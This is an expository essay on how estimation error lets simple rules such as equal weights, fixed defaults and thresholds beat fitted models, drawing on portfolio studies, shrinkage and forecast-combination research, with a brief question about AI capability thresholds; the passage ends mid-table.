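# Simple Rules and Fitted Forecasts under Estimation Error, from Portfolios to AI Risk Thresholds

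## How estimation error lets a simple rule beat a fitted model

A forecaster fits a model by choosing the values of its numerical parameters that best match past observations. Because those observations are limited and noisy, the fitted values differ from the true ones, and this estimation error carries over into the forecasts. A simple rule with numbers fixed in advance has no estimation error. It is usually wrong for a different reason, because its numbers weren't fitted to data, but it can still forecast better than a fitted model, even one whose equation is exactly right.

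Haldane and Madouros (2012) demonstrated this with artificial data in *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech on financial regulation. They generated daily asset returns from a GARCH(3,3) process, in which today's volatility depends on volatility and price surprises over the previous three days. They then forecast volatility with models of the same family, from GARCH(1,1), which has three parameters, through the true model, which has seven, up to GARCH(5,5). With less than about two years of data, the simple model beat the true one. The true model overtook a much simpler one only when the sample passed 100,000 days, some 400 years of trading. Although the true model has the right equation, its seven parameters still have to be estimated, and a few hundred days of returns give poor estimates. The 400-year figure is specific to this process, which roughly resembles US share returns.

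### Bias, variance and noise

In-sample error is a forecaster's error on the data used for fitting. Out-of-sample error is the error on any other data, and it is the only kind that matters for a forecast. The two can move in opposite directions. In *The bias bias*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) drew 5,000 random samples of 50 days from London's temperature record for 2000. They fitted curves to each sample, from a straight line with two parameters to a degree-12 polynomial with thirteen. In-sample error fell as the curves gained parameters. Out-of-sample error fell at first and then rose, and it was lowest for curves of low to middling complexity. A curve with thirteen parameters can bend to fit a few unusually warm days in the sample, which makes it less accurate for the rest of the year.

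Statisticians split the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

If the forecaster could rerun history many times, drawing a fresh sample and refitting the model each time, the forecasts would differ from run to run. Bias is the distance between the average forecast and the true value. Variance is how widely the forecasts scatter around their average. Noise is the variation in outcomes around the true value, which no choice of model removes. The three add up because the noise in a new outcome is unrelated to the old sample, and the forecasts' deviations from their average cancel out.

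A rule without fitted numbers gives the same forecast in every run, so its variance is zero and all its avoidable error is bias. All the avoidable error of a correctly specified fitted model comes from variance, because the model has no bias. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) uses this decomposition to separate explanation from prediction, which researchers often conflate. Someone explaining a phenomenon tries to eliminate bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and should accept some bias in exchange for a larger reduction in variance. In-sample fit can't guide that tradeoff because it doesn't measure variance.

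### Fixing a number or estimating it

In the simplest case, a forecaster estimates one unknown number. Suppose its true value is 0.3 and the forecaster's default estimate is 0. Each observation equals the true value plus noise with variance 1, so the noise is typically about three times as large as the true value.

The default is 0.3 away from the truth, so its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 however many observations there are. The average of n observations is unbiased, so its expected squared error is its variance, which is the noise variance of 1 divided by n. With five observations this is 1/5 = 0.20, more than twice the default's error. The two errors are equal when 1/n = 0.09, at about 11 observations, and with more data the average is more accurate.

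The default's advantage is an average over samples. If the noise is normally distributed, the five-observation estimate is closer to the truth than the default in about half of all samples. It does worse on average because some of its errors are large, and squaring gives large errors more weight. The default's advantage also depends heavily on how close it is to the truth, and simplicity alone gives it no advantage. If the default is 0.1 from the truth, the estimate needs 100 observations to match its average squared error, but if the default is 1 away, a single observation is enough.

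If the model has p parameters, one for each of p independent predictors, estimating each from n observations adds σ²/n to the model's expected squared error, where σ² is the noise variance. Estimating all of them adds pσ²/n. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, derive the same figure for least squares, the standard way of fitting a regression. With twenty parameters and a noise variance of 1, the fitted model needs 20/0.09, or about 222 observations, to match the default if the default's total squared error stays at 0.09.

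That result depends on the "if" condition. If each of the twenty defaults were itself off by 0.3, their total squared error would be 1.8, and the fitted model would again break even at 11 observations. Extra parameters make a fitted model less accurate when most of them add little information.

The figure of 222 is also a minimum, because pσ²/n covers only forecasts at the same predictor values that occurred in the sample. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares, new predictor values can raise the expected error but never lower it. When the predictors are normally distributed, the expected error from estimation becomes pσ²/(n − p − 1), and the break-even sample size rises to about 243. The in-sample error understates the prediction error by 2pσ²/n on average. Half of this gap arises because the model fits some of the noise in the old data, and the other half is the error this adds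 to forecasts of new data. With 20 parameters and 222 observations, the gap is 0.18, twice the default's squared error.

All this holds for regressions with fewer parameters than observations. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, warns that many textbook intuitions about bias and variance come from the in-sample setting and can fail when a model is applied to new cases, as modern machine-learning models routinely are.

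For an ordinary regression, Shmueli gives the general condition under which a model that wrongly omits q predictors forecasts better than the correct model. Take the part of the omitted predictors' contribution that the remaining predictors cannot reproduce, and sum its square over the sample. The smaller model forecasts better when this sum is less than qσ², where σ² is the noise variance. Dividing both sides by n gives the fix-or-estimate comparison again, with zero as the default for every omitted coefficient. The condition is easier to meet when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effects are weak, the omitted variables hardly vary, or the predictors are highly correlated. Correlation matters because the remaining predictors can then reproduce more of what the omitted ones contributed. The simulated share returns probably had several of these features. Daily returns are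 very noisy, and the second and third lags may have added little to the first.

### Shrinkage

So far the forecaster has had to choose between the default and the estimate. Shrinkage is a compromise: it pulls the fitted value part of the way towards the default. With weight w on the estimate, the expected squared error is

w² × (variance of the estimate) + (1 − w)² × (squared distance of the default)

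In the five-observation example that is 0.20w² + 0.09(1 − w)². The minimum lies at w = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.20) = 0.31, where the error is 0.062. The mix beats the default at 0.09 and the estimate at 0.20. As data accumulate, the ideal weight moves towards the estimate:

| Observations | Error of default | Error of estimate | Ideal weight on estimate | Error of ideal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.062 |
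| 11 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The formula for the ideal weight contains the distance between the default and the truth, which the forecaster doesn't know. Five observations are too few to estimate it reliably, because their average has a standard error of about 0.45, larger than the distance itself, which is 0.3. A rough guess at the weight still helps here, since any weight above 0 and below 0.62 beats the default, but the 0.62 also depends on the unknown distance.

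Having many parameters helps, because the spread of the estimates carries information about how far apart the true values are. The statistician Charles Stein discovered in the 1950s that separate averages are not the best estimates of three or more quantities if the aim is a low total squared error. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson explain in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that shrinking the averages lowers the expected total error even when the quantities are unrelated. Shrinking is not guaranteed to lower the expected error for any particular quantity.

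In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) took 18 major-league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages for the rest of it. On a scale where the noise variance is about 1 per player, predicting with each player's own early average gave a total squared error of 17.56, close to the 18 that theory predicts for 18 separate estimates. Shrinking each average towards the group mean, with a weight of only 0.209 on the player's own record, reduced the error to 5.01. The weight was so low because the early averages varied hardly more than they would have by luck alone.

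Predicting the group mean for every player in Efron and Morris's data would have scored about 5.66. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from discarding the eighteen separate estimates, and the calculated weight added a little more. Shrinkage predicted three players less accurately than their own averages did. One was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an exceptional hitter. He started at .400 and hit .346 for the rest of the season, but his shrunken forecast was .290.

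The amount of shrinkage must itself be estimated, so it is also subject to estimation error. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, fitted a model of patients' blood pressure with seven predictors and estimated the factor by which to multiply the fitted effects, where 1 means no shrinkage. They measured the uncertainty by refitting the model to 1,000 random resamples of the same patients. With 262 patients, the factor was 0.94, with a 95% range from 0.77 to 1.18. With a random 50 of them, it was 0.78, with a range from 0.43 to 1.21, which includes both cutting the effects by more than half and enlarging them. Riley and colleagues accept that shrinkage helps on average, but find it "more unreliable when needed most", in small samples.

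Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, simulated thousands of settings and found that a widely used formula shrinks too little when a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients well, and too much when it separates them badly. Resampling had a typical bias of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the formula. In small samples, though, its estimates varied so much that good performance on any one dataset isn't guaranteed. A forecaster with very little data may therefore do as well with a fixed default as with a method that uses the data to estimate how much to shrink.

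### Equal weights, one predictor, one threshold

People call several different things "simple", and the arithmetic above bears on them differently.

Equal weighting keeps all N inputs and gives each the weight 1/N. This removes the error of estimating weights and keeps whatever information the inputs share. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues calculate how much error this removes for an average of two forecasts. If the weight is estimated from data and is independent of the forecasts, the combination's error increases by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. A fixed weight of one half avoids this increase but introduces bias, which grows when one input is much better than the rest. The same trade-off applies to the 1/N portfolio, an equal split of money that sophisticated optimisers have struggled to beat.

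A rule that relies on one predictor gives every other input a weight of zero. Ignoring those inputs reduces accuracy only slightly, but only if they are weak or closely correlated with the chosen predictor. Someone also has to choose that predictor, and choosing the best performer in a small sample reintroduces estimation error.

A threshold rule triggers a set action when one measured quantity passes a set level. Brighton and Gigerenzer describe a retail version in which managers class a customer as inactive after, say, nine months without a purchase. Experienced managers can set the rule's one parameter, the nine months, by judgement instead of fitting it. The rule produces a decision, so squared error is only an indirect guide to its quality. A large measurement error does no harm when a customer is far from the cut-off, while a tiny one near the cut-off can change the decision. Acting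 without need may also be much more or less harmful than failing to act, and an average of squared errors does not reflect that difference.

AI developers and governments use threshold rules too. Some of these rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. Forecasters, meanwhile, fit curves to test results to predict when AI systems will reach dangerous abilities. A simple rule can beat a fitted model when data are scarce and noisy and the rule's default is not far from the truth. Do those conditions hold for decisions about dangerous AI abilities?

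## Equal-weighted portfolios against optimised ones

The 1/N rule splits money equally among N assets. A fourth-century rabbi gave an early version of it, advising people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in goods and a third in cash. The economist Harry Markowitz introduced the modern alternative, mean-variance optimisation, in 1952. It finds the best trade-off between return and risk if the investor knows the assets' expected returns, variances and covariances. In practice, investors have to estimate these from past returns. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) is the best-known test of whether portfolios optimised with such estimates outperform 1/N.

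### From past returns to portfolio weights

Write μ for the list of the assets' expected excess returns, meaning returns above the risk-free interest rate. Write Σ for the covariance matrix, which holds each asset's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of assets elsewhere. The investor picks the weights w that maximise

w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw

The first term is the portfolio's expected excess return, w′Σw is its variance, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The solution is

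w = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing by risk. An asset gets more money if its expected return is high, and less if it is volatile or if its returns move closely with those of other assets. Changing γ scales all the weights by the same factor, so it only affects the split between risky assets and cash. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the mix of risky assets, which is the same for every γ.

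To use the formula, the investor takes the last M months of returns, computes the averages and the sample covariance matrix, and treats them as the true values. N assets require N averages and N(N + 1)/2 variances and covariances, which comes to 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. Ten years of monthly returns on 25 assets contain 3,000 numbers, fewer than nine per estimate.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, a draft of the later article, illustrate the danger with two identical assets. Each has an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The right weights are 50% and 50%. Now suppose the investor puts the first asset's expected return at 9% and gets everything else right. Because the volatilities are equal, the formula makes each weight proportional to the asset's own expected return minus 0.99 times the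 other's:

- first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08
- second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

The two numbers sum to 0.17, and dividing each by that sum gives weights of 635% and −535%. The negative weight is a short sale: the investor borrows the second asset, sells it, and puts the proceeds into the first. Because the two assets move almost in step, the formula treats the estimated one-point gap in their expected returns as a nearly safe profit. Both true expected returns are 8%, so the portfolio's expected return is also 8%, but its volatility is about 26% instead of 20%.

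The error has a large effect because the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.5, the same one-point mistake would give weights of 59% and 41%, which is harmless. Errors in the correlation also matter. An investor who estimated it at 0.95 instead of 0.99 would hold 165% and −65%.

Errors in the means usually harm the portfolio most, because means are so hard to estimate. If returns are independent from month to month, ten years of data leave a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points on each asset's average annual return. The two assets share most of that error, but the gap between their averages still has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the error in the example is of ordinary size. The gap between their estimated volatilities has a standard error of about 0.26 points. If the investor overestimated the first asset's volatility by that much and got the means right, the weights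 would be −14% and 114%, which is a bad portfolio but much better than 635% and −535%.

Sampling returns daily instead of monthly improves the estimates of volatility and correlation, but it does almost nothing to improve the estimate of the average return, whose precision depends on how many years the data span. This fits Palczewski and Palczewski's finding that the share of the damage from estimation error due to covariance errors depends mainly on how often returns are sampled and on the market's ratio of return to risk.

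### Fourteen models and seven datasets

By 2009, economists had spent decades designing optimisers that allow for estimation error. That year, DeMiguel and colleagues compared fourteen models with 1/N. One was the plain formula with sample averages. Several were Bayesian, such as the Bayes-Stein model, which shrinks the average returns towards a common value. Others minimised variance without using the averages, ruled out short sales, or combined two portfolios.

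The seven datasets contained monthly returns on US sectors, US industries, national stock markets, and groups of US shares sorted by company size and by the ratio of book value to market value. Three datasets used the same sorted groups but added different extra portfolios. Most of the data ran from 1963 to 2004. Each month, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated every model on the previous 120 months of data and recorded the resulting portfolio's return in the following month.

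They scored the strategies on three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. The certainty-equivalent return is the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, calculated as the average return minus γ/2 times the variance. Turnover is the share of wealth the strategy trades each month.

These monthly Sharpe ratios come from the 2006 draft, and some figures changed before publication. The in-sample column shows the ratio the optimiser would have achieved with perfect estimates, because it uses all the data in advance.

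| Dataset | Assets | 1/N | Optimised, in-sample | Optimised, out-of-sample | Minimum variance, no short sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 11 | 0.188 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| US industries | 11 | 0.135 | 0.212 | −0.036 | 0.143 |
| National markets | 9 | 0.128 | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.150 |
| Market, size and value portfolios | 3 | 0.224 | 0.285 | 0.219 | 0.249 |
| Sorted groups plus market | 21 | 0.162 | 0.510 | −0.068 | 0.155 |
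| Sorted groups plus four factors | 24 | 0.175 | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.358 |

The plain optimiser did worse than 1/N on every dataset, and came close only where there were three assets. On the industry data, its weights ranged from about −3.8 million per cent to +970,000 per cent. Weights become this extreme when the sum they are divided by is close to zero, as in the two-asset example, where it was 0.17.

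The Bayes-Stein model was hardly better. It beat 1/N only on the three-asset dataset, and not significantly. It shrank the average returns, but the resulting portfolio still relied too heavily on them. Ignoring the averages worked better, even though they make up only 25 of the 350 estimates for a 25-asset portfolio. On the industry data, the minimum-variance portfolio, which ignores them, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.155, against −0.036 for the full optimiser.

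Only two results in the draft showed significantly higher certainty-equivalent returns than 1/N. Both came from optimisers with a ban on short sales, on the same dataset. The 1/N rule traded 2% to 3% of wealth a month to restore equal weights after prices moved. Apart from holding the whole market, almost every other strategy traded more.

DeMiguel and colleagues concluded that none of the fourteen models was consistently better than 1/N, which is a narrower claim than saying 1/N was the best. When the draft ranks the strategies an investor could have followed, 1/N comes first on certainty-equivalent return but fourth on Sharpe ratio, behind two minimum-variance portfolios with limits on their weights and a mixture of minimum variance with 1/N. The tests also had little power, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two strategies are equally good. The sector data left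 only 144 months for scoring after the first 120, and even the gap between Sharpe ratios of 0.188 and 0.079 had a p-value of 0.12.

### Where the 3,000 months come from

In the article's most quoted result, the plain optimiser would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and around 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. DeMiguel and colleagues derived these figures by comparing how much each strategy loses relative to the portfolio of an investor who knows the true means and covariances.

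Let S be the Sharpe ratio of the truly optimal portfolio and E that of the equal-weighted one. The investor who uses 1/N loses (S² − E²)/2γ, however much data there is. If the covariances are known and only the means need estimating, the optimiser loses (N/M)/2γ on average. The two losses are equal when

M = N / (S² − E²)

DeMiguel and colleagues took monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 for the optimal portfolio (S) and 0.12 for the equal-weighted one (E) from their simulation of the US stock market. Then S² − E² = 0.0225 − 0.0144 = 0.0081, so the break-even sample is 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months, with 25 assets and about 6,170 months with 50. The break-even sample for a regression has the same form, with the number of estimated parameters in the numerator and the squared bias of the default in the denominator.

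The full formula also allows for unknown covariances, which raises the requirement for 25 assets from 3,000 months to about 3,240. If the investor knew the means and had to estimate only the covariances, about 150 months would be enough, so almost all of the 3,000 months are needed to estimate the 25 mean returns.

The answer is very sensitive to the two Sharpe ratios, because the formula divides by the small gap between their squares. For 25 assets, with means and covariances both estimated, it gives:

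| Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio | Sharpe ratio of 1/N | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | about 320 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | about 950 |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | about 1,670 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | about 3,240 |
| 0.148 | 0.145 | about 29,200 |

The first row resembles the sector data, and the last row comes from a simulated market in the draft. An investor who doesn't know how far 1/N is from the best portfolio can't tell whether 30 years of data are enough or whether even 2,000 would be too few.

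The derivation assumes that returns are normally distributed and independent over time, and that their means and covariances never change, which is implausible for a stock market over 250 years. It also lets the 1/N investor choose the ideal split between shares and cash, which requires knowing the means and covariances that 1/N avoids estimating. The derivation applies only to the plain optimiser. DeMiguel and colleagues tested the more careful models on simulated returns driven by a single market factor, and found that those models shortened the necessary window only moderately.

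In *Markowitz meets Talmud*, Tu and Zhou (2011) pointed out that this simulated market suits 1/N. Its assets' sensitivities to the market are spread evenly around 1, and no asset earns more or less than its market risk justifies. An equal split among them is therefore close to the market portfolio, the best one available. With 25 assets and a γ of 3, the 1/N investor got a utility of 3.89% a year, when the maximum was 4.17%. Tu and Zhou then simulated a market with three factors and small mispricings, where optimisers had much more to gain. There the 1/N investor got 3.85% and the maximum was 14.60%.

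### More data, and more recent data

In a 2010 article defending optimisation, Kritzman, Page and Turkington blamed its poor record on short estimation windows. DeMiguel and colleagues had already tried keeping all past data, instead of dropping the oldest month each time a new one was added, and reported only a slight improvement.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the full 2009 comparison with returns up to 2023 and charged every strategy half a per cent of the amount traded. With 120-month windows, the original strategies beat 1/N significantly on Sharpe ratio in 19 cases, compared with 5 in the 2009 article, and on certainty-equivalent return in 12 cases, compared with 2. Still, no strategy won on every dataset and measure.

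The 19 wins are weaker evidence than they first appear. If no strategy had a real advantage, the 72 comparisons would still produce about seven wins at the 10% level by chance, and eight of the 19 are significant only at that level. Four of the six datasets also begin in 1982, so they share more than twenty years with the original ones. But the clearest wins are hard to explain by chance. On the sorted groups with four factors, the plain optimiser had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for 1/N.

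Gelmini and Uberti attribute the change to more volatile markets. They cite a remark by DeMiguel and colleagues that optimisers should do relatively better when idiosyncratic volatility (price movements specific to one asset) is high. However, the shocks they point to, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, hit whole markets at once, and Gelmini and Uberti didn't test the explanation separately.

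With a growing estimation window, the number of significant wins on Sharpe ratio rose to 24. The plain optimiser's Sharpe ratio on the industry data rose from 0.06 to 0.39, against 0.22 for 1/N. This supports the complaint about short windows more than the original study did. But a growing window doesn't always lift the optimiser above 1/N. On the sector data, its Sharpe ratio was only 0.12, against 0.22 for 1/N.

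Requiring a strategy to beat 1/N on every dataset is a demanding test, and 1/N would itself fail if it had to beat the optimised portfolios on all of them. An investor has to choose for one set of assets, and would like to know in advance whether 1/N or an optimised portfolio will do better on that set.

### Constraints and mixtures

Fund managers often ban short sales for legal or practical reasons, and the ban also reduces estimation error. In the two-asset example, it changes the weights from 635% and −535% to 100% and 0%. Without a ban, the investor would get the same portfolio by raising the second asset's estimated return from 8% to 8.91%, because 8.91 − 0.99 × 9 is zero. The ban therefore has the same effect as shrinking the gap between the assets' estimated returns from 1 percentage point to 0.09.

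Jagannathan and Ma showed in 2003 that banning short sales in the minimum-variance portfolio has a similar effect on the covariance matrix. The ban makes extreme entries, which are the most likely to be errors, less extreme. DeMiguel and colleagues recount that Jagannathan and Ma found the ordinary sample covariance matrix did almost as well as more refined estimates when the ban was in place.

Like other kinds of shrinkage, a ban improves performance when data are scarce and reduces it when they are plentiful. In the draft's simulation with ten assets and 120 months of data, the ban raised the optimiser's Sharpe ratio from about zero to 0.097. With 6,000 months, it lowered the ratio from 0.142 to 0.128. The equal-weighted portfolio's ratio was 0.136 throughout, always higher than the constrained optimiser's.

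A stronger constraint did better on real data. DeMiguel and colleagues tried a minimum-variance portfolio in which every asset had to receive at least half of its equal-weighted share. This arbitrary compromise between optimising and equal weighting had the best average rank on Sharpe ratio of all the strategies an investor could have used.

Investors can also limit estimation error by holding fewer assets. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) gives a method for choosing how many to hold, based on the estimation risk that comes with that number, and lets the investor choose which ones.

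Tu and Zhou instead mixed 1/N with an optimised portfolio. The ideal weight on the optimised part follows the usual shrinkage formula. In their three-factor simulation with 25 assets and 120 months of data, the ideal weight on the plain Markowitz rule was 16%. Investors have to estimate this weight, and Tu and Zhou's method gave 21% on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The Markowitz rule alone had a utility of −81% a year, while the mixture had 3.84%, practically the same as 1/N.

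Mixing 1/N with a better optimiser helped more. Kan and Zhou's rule adds a minimum-variance portfolio to offset estimation error. On the same simulated data, it scored 1.61% by itself and 5.09% when mixed with 1/N, compared with 3.85% for 1/N alone. An investor with perfect knowledge would have scored 14.60%, so even the mixture missed most of the possible gain.

On real data, the mixture with the Kan and Zhou rule had a higher certainty-equivalent return than 1/N on five of seven datasets with 120-month windows, and on six of seven with 240-month windows. Some of the gaps were large. On the sorted groups plus the market, the mixture's certainty-equivalent return was 29.0% a year, compared with 5.3% for 1/N. These figures exclude trading costs, which matter for a strategy that keeps changing its weights.

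With the shorter window, optimised portfolios beat equal weighting on the five datasets that contain portfolios built on company size or book-to-market ratio, and lost on the two that don't, the industries and the national markets. Researchers constructed the size and book-to-market portfolios because they had already noticed unusual returns there, so an optimiser tested on them has unusually large differences in return to exploit.

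The choice of data can also favour 1/N. Every asset in the datasets of DeMiguel and colleagues was itself a portfolio or an index, so most company-specific risk had been diversified away before any strategy was applied. Gelmini and Uberti note that this also makes the assets more alike in risk, and equal weighting does little harm when assets are alike.

### When equal weights are optimal

Two papers from 2026 state exactly how alike the assets have to be. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers an investor who only wants the lowest variance. Equal weights achieve it exactly when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum, or equivalently, when a vector of ones is an eigenvector of the matrix.

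The assets don't have to be identical for that. Take three assets with this covariance matrix:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Asset A is riskier than the others but moves less closely with them. Because each row of the covariance matrix sums to 6, adding a little money to any of the three assets in an equal-weighted portfolio would raise its variance by the same amount, so moving money between them would not lower the variance.

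An investor who also cares about return needs a different condition. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, uses the fact that a portfolio has the highest possible Sharpe ratio only if the assets' expected excess returns are proportional to Σw. For equal weights, Σw is the list of Σ's row sums, each divided by N. The row sums can then differ, provided that an asset that adds twice as much risk to the equal-weighted portfolio also has twice the expected excess return.

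Real assets almost never meet this condition exactly. Noguer i Alonso proves that the loss from equal weighting grows with the square of the departure from the condition, so small departures cause little loss. Suppose two assets each have a volatility of 20%, their correlation is 0.5, and their expected excess returns are 9% and 8%. The equal-weighted portfolio's Sharpe ratio is then about 0.5% below the best possible. If the returns are 9.5% and 7.5%, doubling the gap, the loss is about 2%.

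How much a given departure lowers the Sharpe ratio depends on the covariance matrix, though. At a correlation of 0.99, with true means of 9% and 8%, equal weights would lose 23% of the best Sharpe ratio. An investor could then gain a lot from knowing which asset is better, but couldn't reliably learn this from ten years of data, since the standard error of the gap is 0.9 points.

Equal weights are also the right choice for an investor who has no information that distinguishes the assets. Noguer i Alonso proves that if swapping the assets' names would leave the investor's beliefs unchanged, the best portfolio under those beliefs is 1/N. The assets themselves may be very different, because the condition applies only to the investor's beliefs.

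More assets mean more parameters to estimate, but an equal split (1/N) among many assets averages away more of the risk specific to each. Yuan and Zhou prove in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* that 1/N approaches the optimum as the number of assets grows, if a single factor drives returns and the remaining risk can be diversified away. They find that combining 1/N with an estimated portfolio can beat 1/N alone when there are few assets. With many assets, they beat it by adding portfolios based on known return anomalies or on machine learning, as long as those are profitable.

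Feng and colleagues check the row-sum condition on data to decide how far to shrink towards equal weights. They applied the method to 13 forecasts of the return on US shares from 1996 to 2019, where the covariance matrix describes the forecasts' errors instead of asset returns. For forecasts one month ahead, the data came close to meeting the condition, and the method put nearly all the weight on the equal average. Its forecasts beat both the plain average and the fully optimised weights, although the overall gains were smaller with data extended to 2024. At horizons of one and two years, the errors were further from meeting the condition, and a version of the optimised weights that corrects for bias and favours recent data did best.

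## Averaging forecasts with equal or estimated weights

In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger published the first general analysis of how to weight several forecasts of the same quantity. Their method has the same mathematics as the minimum-variance portfolio, with forecast errors in place of asset returns. *Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011) restates their basic result that the best weighted average of two forecasts is generally more accurate than either one alone, even if one of them is clearly worse. The worse forecast can help because some of its errors offset errors in the better one.

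### The best weight on two forecasts

Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, so neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is lowest when

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts.

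If two forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the first forecast is (1.44 − 0.6) / (1 + 1.44 − 1.2) = 0.68. The combined error has a variance of 0.871, compared with 1 for the better forecast alone. Equal weights give a variance of 0.910, so they achieve about 70% of the possible improvement without requiring any estimates.

To use the formula, the forecaster has to estimate the weight from past errors. According to *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025), estimating the weights on m forecasts from n past observations multiplies the optimal variance by about 1 + (m − 1)/n. With two forecasts, that adds 0.871/n. Equal weights add 0.910 − 0.871 = 0.039 however much data there is. The two increases are equal at about 22 past observations, and equal weights do better on average with fewer. With 10 past observations, the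 estimated weight gives an expected variance of 0.958, hardly better than using the first forecast alone. With 40, it gives 0.893.

At the break-even point, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.18, equal to the distance between 0.5 and the best weight of 0.68. The figure of 22 is a best case for estimation because it is based on variances and a correlation that never change. The small-sample correction for normally distributed data raises it to about 24.

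### The forecast combination puzzle

A regression that estimates the weights can produce equal ones if those are best, so with enough data it should do at least as well as the plain average. In practice it often does worse, which Stock and Watson (2004) named the forecast combination puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*.

Stock and Watson forecast output growth using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country, and made a separate forecast from each predictor. On average, these forecasts were worse than an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values, and their accuracy varied over time and across countries. But combinations of them often beat the autoregression, and the most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, responded least to the recent performance of individual forecasts. Stock and Watson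 had earlier compared 49 forecasting methods on a large number of US economic series. Elliott (2011) reports in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* that combining those methods worked better than relying on any one of them, and that the mean and the median worked best.

Other weights sometimes beat the plain average. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues tested many weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat the plain average for economic growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

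Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to finite-sample error in the weights, and support this with a small simulation and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's datasets. In that dataset, they judged the average's advantage too small to matter in practice. They also support the common advice to ignore the correlation between the errors when estimating weights. The formula then simplifies to σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). In the worked example, it gives a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.68, and a variance of 0.880 instead of 0.871. The simpler weight is slightly wrong, but it varies much less from sample to sample.

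Claeskens and colleagues formalized the same idea. Earlier work had derived the best weights as if they were fixed, then replaced them with estimates. An estimated weight adds variance and can also add bias. If the estimated weight on the first forecast tends to be high when that forecast is above the second, the combination will be too high on average, even though both forecasts are unbiased. The combination is also no longer guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the better forecast.

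To see how large these effects are, Claeskens and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecast used only the latest value and the other only the value before it. They estimated the weight from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times for each setting. Three of their settings gave these error variances:

| Gap between the forecasts' error standard deviations | Equal weights | Estimated weight, ignoring correlation | Estimated optimal weight |
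|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 6% | 1.312 | 1.310 | 1.349 |
| 51% | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the forecasts were equally accurate, estimating the optimal weight raised the variance by 3.5%, close to the 1/30 that the formula predicts. When one forecast was much better, estimating the weight lowered the variance by 16%. The bias was negligible in every setting, so any loss of accuracy from estimating the weight came from the extra variance.

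### How much the best weights can gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights improve little on equal weights. If they could halve the forecast error, even poor estimates of them would help. Elliott therefore asked how large the gain can be.

With two forecasts, the gain from using the best weight instead of equal weights is

(σ₂² − σ₁²)² / (4 × the variance of the difference between the forecasts)

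In the worked example that is 0.44²/4.96 = 0.039. The numerator squares the gap between the two variances, so the gain shrinks quickly as the forecasters become more alike. Keeping the first standard deviation at 1 and the correlation at 0.5 gives:

| Second forecast's error standard deviation | Best weight on the first | Variance with best weight | Variance with equal weights | Past forecasts needed to break even |
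|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 | never |
| 1.1 | 0.59 | 0.818 | 0.828 | about 82 |
| 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.871 | 0.910 | about 22 |
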